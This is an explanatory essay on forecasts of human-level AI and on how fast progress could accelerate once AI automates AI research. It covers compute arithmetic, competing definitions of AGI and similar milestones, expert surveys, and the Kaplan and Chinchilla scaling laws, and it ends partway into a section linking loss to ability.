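# Timelines to Human-Level AI and the Speed of Progress After It

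## Background: neural networks, compute and the argument in outline

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, usually one comparable to people's. A careful timeline is a probability distribution over years rather than a single date. Takeoff is the course and speed of progress from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, makes the same distinction. One influential argument about both timelines and takeoff extrapolates trends in neural networks, data and computing power to a human scale, and adds that AI at that scale will speed up AI research.

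### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses examples to set those numbers. For example, a courier firm might want to predict how long a delivery takes from its distance. A very simple model multiplies the distance by one number (a weight) and adds another (a bias), so it has two parameters. If the weight starts at 1 and the bias at 0, the model predicts 1 × 2 + 0 = 2 minutes for a 2 km delivery that actually took 7 minutes. The prediction is 5 minutes short, and squaring that gives an error of 25.

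Calculus gives the slope of the squared error for each parameter: −20 for the weight and −10 for the bias. Negative slopes mean that raising either number slightly would shrink the error. The training program therefore raises each one by a small step, say 0.05 times the size of its slope. The weight becomes 2, the bias 0.5, the prediction 4.5 minutes and the squared error 6.25. The program repeats this with one delivery after another until the two numbers settle near values that fit whatever pattern the deliveries contain.

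A real network has many of these units, or "neurons", arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without that step, any stack of layers would reduce to one big weighted sum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives image recognition as an example: early layers learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features come from the same kind of adjustment that changed the courier model's two numbers, and nobody writes them in by hand.

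The examples are called training data. For a large language model, they are text, which developers split into tokens. Tokens may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US congressional commission wrote for lawmakers. The model's task in training is to predict the next token.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. If the courier model above predicts 10.5 minutes for a 5 km delivery outside its training data and the delivery takes 14, the squared error is 12.25. The model's loss is the average squared error over many such deliveries. A language model's loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next.

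Users care about how well a model performs tasks, rather than about its loss. A benchmark is a standardised test of tasks such as answering science questions or fixing code. USCC warns that a high benchmark score does not always carry over to real use. Benchmark scores also don't have to move in step with loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models whose skill at adding large numbers jumped sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, while overall performance was improving steadily.

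### Compute, for training and for running

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens FLOP to a stock and FLOP/s to a flow. A machine running at one petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations a second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That one machine would need about 3,200 years to do as much, so developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Estimates of the brain's computing power are rates, while the compute used in a training run is a total, so comparing them requires choosing a length of time.

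Training a model and running it (inference) have very different costs. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses a common rule of thumb: each parameter costs about 2 FLOP per token when the model makes a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Training also has to work out the slopes, which costs about twice as much again, for a total of 6. So for *N* parameters and *D* tokens:

- training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP;
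- running takes roughly 2 × *N* FLOP for each token the model reads or writes.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. On arithmetic alone, the compute used to train the model once would be enough to generate about thirty billion answers. The roboticist Moravec (1998) pointed out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that animals each have to learn for themselves, but engineers can train one machine slowly and expensively and then copy the result into any number of others. Similarly, a developer that has trained one capable AI researcher can run a great many copies of it.

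The gap has narrowed somewhat. Newer "reasoning" systems write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results on hard problems and uses more compute per answer.

Developers also find methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses this as a "compute-equivalent gain". If an old method needs compute *C* to reach some performance and a new one needs only *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*, so a method that needs a quarter of the compute has a gain of 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also describes algorithmic progress as the increase over time in the capability that a fixed amount of training compute produces.

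Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that frontier training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and that algorithms add a gain of about 3-fold, so effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. Multiplying the two assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead writes the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), because some improvements raise efficiency much more in large runs than in small ones.

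### The argument in six premises

With these terms the argument is short enough to write out.

1. Neural networks perform predictably better as developers add training data and compute.
2. Forecasters can estimate the scale at which a network would match a human.
3. Chips are getting cheaper and budgets larger fast enough for developers to reach that scale soon.
4. AI at that level can do AI research.
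5. Cheap compute then lets those AI researchers test many designs quickly.
6. The improvements they find make for better or more numerous AI researchers, so gains feed further gains.

Turchin's *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* contains most of these pieces and draws on data up to 2018. Turchin looked for the earliest plausible date of dangerous AI, not the most likely one, reasoning that an engineer needs to know how soon a bridge might fail rather than the median year of its collapse.

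Premises 1 to 3 together imply a date for human-level AI. If matching a human takes a thousand times today's largest effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is three years. If it takes a million times, the wait is six years. A thousandfold error in premise 2 therefore shifts the date by only three years at that growth rate, but would shift it by about ten years if effective compute merely doubled each year.

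Premises 4 to 6 concern how fast progress is once AI can do the research, not when that will happen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues from growth rates. Worldwide human research effort rises by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This hardly matters while AI's share is tiny, but when it becomes comparable to the human share, growth in the combined total jumps. Turchin adds that even if computation never got cheaper, a bigger computer would finish each experiment sooner, which would save on salaries and let researchers test more ideas.

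One half of the argument could be right and the other wrong. Even if AI matches human researchers on schedule, progress might not accelerate much, because researchers spend a lot of their time waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that goals in AI research are often ambiguous and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has helped. A million AI researchers sharing one cluster of chips would also have to wait their turn to use it. The report describes a pilot survey on whether, in the next few years, AI might advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, gave it 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. These opinions predate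 2026, but they show that informed people can accept that AI will be able to do research and still doubt that progress will speed up this much.

Suppose instead that the trends break, perhaps because data run short or investors lose patience, and human-level AI arrives decades late by a method nobody has thought of yet. Premises 1 to 3 would have failed as a forecast. But developers could still copy the resulting AI researchers, and compute would probably be cheaper by then, so the case for acceleration would be, if anything, a bit stronger.

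Timelines and takeoff are logically separate but overlap in practice. AI that automates only part of AI research may already speed it up, which would bring the human-level date forward. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calculates timelines and takeoff together for much the same reason. Its forecast for full coding automation moved back by about three to five years, in large part because its developers became less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. Definitions of takeoff differ on whether to include this earlier period. The Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff* measures from a threshold such as human level to superintelligence, with a "soft" takeoff lasting years or decades. A definition published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts earlier, when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value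 in 2020), and ends at 100%.

### Where the idea came from

The argument about speed is older than the one about timelines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage, including Good's condition, which many retellings omit, that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning about what would happen afterwards didn't depend on it.

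Moravec estimated when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power. On Moravec's account, progress in machine vision had followed the available hardware. A computer doing 1 million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line, and one doing 100 million could follow a road. To estimate the brain's power, Moravec started with the retina, which does work similar to that of existing vision programs. The retina makes a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. At about 100 instructions per detection, matching it takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Extrapolating the fall in computing prices, Moravec expected affordable machines of that power in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls lower estimates of 10¹² in the 1970s and 10¹³ in the 1980s.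 By 2004, Moravec expected a $1,000 machine with the power of a brain by about 2030.

Ray Kurzweil joined the two halves. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and has $1,000 buying that much around 2023. It also contains a small model of the feedback in premise 6. Let *W* be knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a unit of money buys. If *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, then

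d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *W*,

and knowledge grows exponentially, with a doubling time that never changes. So feedback by itself does not produce acceleration. Kurzweil gets acceleration by adding a second ingredient, exponentially growing spending on computation, and the doubling time then shrinks. If instead knowledge fed back more than proportionally (*W* raised to a power above 1), the equation would reach infinity at a finite date, which Kurzweil found hard to believe in a world of finite resources.

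Muehlhauser reviewed this kind of forecast in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project and gave it very little weight. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Hardware forecasts agreed fairly well with surveys of experts, but Muehlhauser suspected that many experts had taken their dates from Moravec and Kurzweil.

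Researchers had known about neural networks for decades, but in 2012 networks with many layers began to beat other methods by wide margins. Turchin credits cheap computation on graphics chips and large datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures. Error rates on ImageNet fell from 27% in 2011 to about 5%, roughly the human rate, in 2015. Moravec and Kurzweil could extrapolate only the price of computation, and had to assume that machines would become intelligent as it fell. After 2012 forecasters could instead plot the performance of neural networks against their size, data and compute, and extrapolate those curves.

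## What counts as human-level AI

To get a date by extrapolating a curve, a forecaster must first decide how high the curve has to go. Forecasters usually choose "human level", but they mean very different things by it. A usable definition has to specify which tasks count, which people the AI must match, how much it may cost to run and how often it may fail. Hardly any definitions in use give a maximum failure rate.

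### The milestones

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers three times about two milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, is the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both include physical work such as surgery, so software that can only read and write reaches neither. Respondents had to consider when such machines could be built, even if nobody used them.

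*Timelines to Transformative AI*, by the AI safety research group Convergence Analysis, defines transformative AI as AI capable of changing society at least as much as the industrial and agricultural revolutions did. A system could meet this definition while still in the laboratory, although society would change only once people adopted it widely. Transformative AI could therefore be hard to recognise when it arrives, because someone would have to judge what effect it would have if people used it.

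Two founders of Google DeepMind use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for different levels of ability. Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In November 2026, according to Digg, Legg put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He has given human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028 since 2001, according to the AI Futures Project. Demis Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. He expects it within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His proposed test is whether a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis's definition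 requires far more than Legg's, but his date is only a year or two later, which makes sense only if AI advances quickly from ordinary human ability to Einstein's.

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and defines milestones by the staff an AI could replace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the company's best human researcher at "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Despite the name, it doesn't have to beat that person. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. The project's working test for TED-AI is a bit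 looser. The AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

The most complete definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which describes a survey of a standing panel. The definition requires AGI to be commercially available and sets explicit levels for tasks, people and cost.

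| Milestone | Tasks | People to match or beat | Cost limit | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, including physical ones | Human workers (beat) | Below human cost | No figure |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, including physical ones | Human workers (beat) | Below human cost | No figure |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 (beat) | 5 times human labour | No figure |
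| Transformative AI | Any that would transform society | None | None | No figure |
| Minimal AGI | Typical cognitive tasks | Typical person (match) | None | No figure |
| Hassabis's AGI | Full range of cognitive abilities | People at their best (match) | None | No figure |
| Automated Coder | All coding at an AI company | Its coders, working without AI (match) | 5% of the company's compute | Enough to replace them |
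| Superhuman AI Researcher | All software research at an AI company | Its researchers, if all were as good as the best (match) | 1% of compute, plus 5% for coding | Enough to replace them |
| TED-AI | 95% of US remote jobs | Top experts (match) | Half of US AI compute for any 10% of those jobs | Enough to do the job |

Whether a system qualifies as human-level AI can depend on cost alone. Suppose an AI does a day of legal work that a person would do for $500, and running it costs $2,000. That is within the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of $2,500, but the AI would not count as HLMI until it cost less than $500 to run.

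The AI Futures Project's definitions account for reliability indirectly. A company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI has already considered the bugs the AI introduces. This approach is sensible because how much a mistake matters depends on the job, but it means outsiders can't check the milestone with a benchmark.

### How wording moves the date

In autumn 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked 1,714 of them the HLMI question and 774 the question about full automation of labour. Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

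The average forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The corresponding dates for full automation of labour were 2037 and 2116.

A gap of 69 years in this direction makes little sense. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation, so full automation of labour should be feasible no later than HLMI. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents, put full automation 122 years away.

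Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through real jobs may make automation seem harder. Respondents may also have forecast adoption despite being told not to, as Convergence Analysis suspects, because the word "automation" suggests that machines are actually in use.

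Even the answer format affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents estimated the probability of HLMI by specified years, and the other half estimated the years by which HLMI would reach specified probabilities. The 50% date was 2057 in the first format and 2040 in the second. The headline date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

In older surveys that Convergence Analysis collected, easier milestones don't reliably get earlier dates. In 2018, experts gave a 50% chance that by 2068 AI could do 99% of paid tasks as well as people. That milestone is easier than HLMI, yet in 2016 AI Impacts' respondents had put HLMI at about 2061.

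Sources also define HLMI differently. In discussing the 69-year gap, a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes HLMI as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This much weaker definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the 2025 round of a forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for an "HLMI" that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Some of the difference between 2030 and 2047 comes from leaving out physical work, but the forecasts also came from different people at a later date.

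In the Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, run in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists by the institute's definition. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' 50% date was 2047.

Panellists forecast when their colleagues would agree, which may be some time after the system exists. The 2050 date is also conditional on agreement before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts that year at about 2057. Combining medians like this is rough, but it shows that the experts' even-odds date is several years later than 2050.

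Forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress, which bears on how much weight these surveys deserve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In mathematics, for example, survey respondents in 2023 thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award. In another survey in 2025, a quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about prime numbers that had stood for 167 years,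 according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

One early success doesn't refute a forecast that gave a 50% chance by a later date, since the forecast also allowed some chance of it happening sooner. But Todd scored many forecasts and found the same kind of error. Survey medians are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and if they are wrong, they are probably too late.

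### Proofs and coffee mugs

In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs at the front that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times, without tools.

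The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their calculated rate of getting a whole family of questions right four times over, which takes sixteen correct answers, averaged 86%. If errors fell at random, a single-try accuracy of 97% would give only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The actual figure is higher because models make many of their errors on the same few questions. About three quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

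The study doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong, and they dropped any family if fewer than three of four human raters solved its original question. This selection favoured people over models, yet individual raters still got only 90.8% of the remaining originals right. Each rater answered a question only once, so there is no human score comparable to the 86%. Someone who got 90.8% of answers right, and whose errors fell at random, would get sixteen in a row right about 21% of the time. Real people's errors would cluster too, so the true figure is presumably higher, but it may well be below 86%.

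The study shows that people and models fail at different kinds of tasks. On the full set of candidate questions, people did worst at mathematical and rule-following tasks and best at visual ones, while models had the opposite order. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four raters named a real treaty.

Would a single system count as human-level if it could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and scored like the best models on this exam? The system is hypothetical because the models that Kelly and colleagues tested may not be the ones behind the proof.

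The system isn't HLMI and hasn't achieved full automation of labour, because it can't wire a house. Its proof is irrelevant to Minimal AGI, because typical people don't prove famous conjectures. Whether it qualifies as Minimal AGI depends on whether it must do well on average across tasks or succeed at each one. On average it beats the raters, but it repeatedly fails some questions that nearly anyone can answer. Legg evidently doesn't think Minimal AGI has arrived, since he was still giving odds on it in late November.

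The proof is better evidence for AGI as Hassabis defines it, but it falls short of the Einstein test because somebody else had posed the conjecture, whereas Einstein had to come up with the theory. VentureBeat also notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows the system to fail a tenth of the tasks in an occupation, but requires it to pass in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. Poor counting could disqualify it from examining medical scans, though it would hardly matter in tax law. TED-AI is less strict here, since a system can meet it while being unable to do 5% of remote jobs at all. If the system could do enough science to remake the economy, it would be transformative AI no matter how poorly it counted.

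We can learn little from either result about the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher. Those milestones depend on whether an AI company could do without its staff. A system could make that possible even if it failed every visual question in the exam, provided that the company's work rarely depends on pictures.

So no definition clearly counts this system as human-level, though it might qualify as transformative AI. In September 2026, however, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition. It adds that even with a definition, you would have to decide how much of the software around a model counts as part of the system before judging whether the system matches people. On ARC-AGI-3,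 a test in which models explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

### Whether skill at AI research is enough

The case for acceleration requires AI that can do AI research and, on the face of it, nothing else. An AI that designs better AI can start the feedback loop even if it can't fold laundry or count mugs.

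Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes this case about two abilities that he thinks current systems may lack: learning continually on the job, and learning from as few examples as people need. He thinks AI research could probably speed up dramatically without either. A developer could pool what thousands of deployed agents learn, give them huge files of notes to work from and update the model regularly. Once research had sped up, the AI researchers could work on the missing abilities. If Kokotajlo is right, a weakness outside AI research would only delay human-level performance at everything else, and probably not by much.

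The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives this view some support because it shows that AI can be extraordinary in one field while remaining unreliable in others. But a program can check a proof, so a wrong attempt wastes little time, and AI research only partly shares this advantage. An AI researcher can quickly check whether code runs. It is much harder to check whether an idea deserves a month on a large cluster of chips, and as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, researchers may wait a long time to find out. Without checks, errors add up. If a project has 50 steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 22%.

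In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. If they are right, AI research comes near the end of the list, and waiting for AI to master it is almost the same as waiting for AI to master everything. The mathematical results of 2026 make this less plausible than it was. The respondents were also computer scientists, who might be expected to name their own field.

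Another objection is that being good at AI research may not make AI good at other things. The AI Futures Project calculates progress in AI research in detail, but says its translation of that progress into general ability is very rough. Faster research could produce AI that is much better at programming but only slightly better at management or law.

Researchers are divided on how likely explosive growth is. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know more about how research there works but also have more incentive to believe in it. Forecasts are weak evidence too. In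 a pilot survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, most forecasters doubted a large acceleration, but the survey had only eight experts and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025).

The view that acceleration requires automating only AI research seems right, as long as that means all of AI research. Suppose coding takes up 60% of a research team's time and an AI does it instantly. The other 40% still takes as long as before, so the team works at most 2.5 times as fast. If the AI also did three quarters of the remaining work instantly, the limit would rise to ten times, and it disappears only when no step depends on a person. The relevant milestone for acceleration is therefore the Superhuman AI Researcher rather than the Automated Coder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect it in 2027 unless developers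 deliberately slow down, decades before most of the survey dates for human-level AI.

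## How performance grows with data and compute

Extrapolating to human-level AI, however it is defined, works only if performance depends on data and compute in a regular way. Researchers began measuring that dependence at large scale in 2017 and found that loss follows very regular curves. Performance on the tasks people want done follows much less regular curves, and in 2026 even the loss record of one leading company bent sharply.

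### From images to text

Between 2012 and 2017, vision researchers built bigger networks and used faster chips, but mostly kept training on the same million ImageNet pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained a standard 101-layer network on 300 million pictures, which took two months on 50 graphics chips. An algorithm had sorted the pictures into 18,291 categories and got about a fifth of the labels wrong. The team then adapted the trained network to other tasks, such as finding the objects in a photograph.

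Performance on these tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. Going from 10 million images to 100 million, for example, helps as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. The gains were modest. On ImageNet, the network first trained on the 300 million images got 79.2% right, against 77.5% for one trained on ImageNet alone. Bigger networks gained more from the data. In object detection, a 152-layer network improved by 3 points and a 50-layer one by only 1.87. Turchin later used this work to estimate the scale at which a network would match a human.

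A logarithmic rule can't hold forever, because a score that keeps gaining the same number of points will eventually pass 100%. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, found a rule without this defect by measuring error instead. Working at the Chinese company Baidu, they trained networks on larger and larger portions of datasets in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law:

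error = *a* × *D*^(−β),

where *D* is the amount of data. Each tenfold increase in data then removes the same *fraction* of the error. The exponent β ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, which makes an enormous difference. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the data halves the error, while with 0.07 it removes only 15%.

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so people are tempted to extend it. Better network designs lowered the line but hardly changed its slope, so improving the design had the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor. Hestness and colleagues also expected the power law to stop holding at both ends of the line. A network can only guess when it has very few examples, and some error will remain however much data it gets, for instance because some of the labels are wrong.

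Language model performance is usually measured by loss. To calculate it, you take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If those probabilities were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the loss is 1.07. Loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here 2.9, which is roughly how many equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing between.

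*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that, for many language models trained at OpenAI, loss fell as a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting performance. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11%, and details such as the number of layers mattered little. A formula that gives a model's loss from its parameters, data or compute is called a scaling law.

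The study also advised that, given ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and MT-NLG 530 billion, yet all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### How to split a training budget

That advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best split between parameters and data.

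One method was to train models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and note which had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. Another was to fix compute at nine levels and vary the model's size. At each level, a medium-sized model had the lowest loss, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones used up the compute before they had trained on enough text. The last method was to fit a single formula to all the results. With ten times the compute, the best model is 3.2, 3.1 or 2.9 times larger by the three methods respectively, so data should grow about as fast as parameters.

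According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues had overestimated the importance of model size relative to data, partly because of how they measured loss. Training works best when the steps that adjust the parameters shrink towards the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule of step sizes for every model and read off the loss partway through, when the steps were still large, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. The earlier study had also relied heavily on small models, many with under 100 million parameters.

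Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction. Their results implied that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained with the same compute on about four times the data, would perform better. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher and the other large models of the day on a wide range of tasks. This is much better evidence than a good fit to the earlier training runs, because the largest model behind the prediction had less than a quarter of Chinchilla's parameters.

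Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget, but developers also have to pay for running the model. Halving the number of parameters roughly halves the cost of every answer, so many developers train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter and accept a somewhat higher loss than they could have reached with the same training compute.

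### The formula, term by term

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *L* is loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs.

- *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, since nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next, so loss can't fall below this floor.
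- *A*/*N*^α is the penalty for having a finite network. It shrinks as parameters increase.
- *B*/*D*^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. It shrinks as tokens increase.

The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Here is the calculation for Gopher, Chinchilla, and a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute. Since compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, splitting a tenfold increase evenly between *N* and *D* means multiplying each by √10, about 3.16.

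| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

Gopher was limited mainly by its training data, with a data penalty nearly five times its parameter penalty. Going from Chinchilla to the bigger model lowers the loss by only about 4%, but that is 29% of the reducible loss. Further tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.05 and then 0.04, so the gains diminish.

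How much models can still improve depends heavily on *E*, which is hard to estimate because no model's loss gets close to it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to a partial reconstruction of the original data. It found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow for the number of runs, and estimated *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 with ten times the compute. Both fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but the gap between Chinchilla and a perfect predictor is 0.25 in the original fit and only 0.16 in the new one.

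In this formula, the best number of parameters grows as compute raised to the power β/(α + β). The original constants put that power somewhat below a half, which disagreed slightly with the other two methods. The new constants resolve the disagreement by giving 0.51. The equal split between parameters and data therefore looks well supported, but the estimate of the floor looks much less certain. The formula also assumes that developers have fresh text to train on, and the supply of such text is limited.

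### From loss to ability

A forecaster can't work out which jobs a model can do from the fact that its loss is 1.86 rather than 1.94. Loss predicts ability only loosely for several reasons, including how people score tests.

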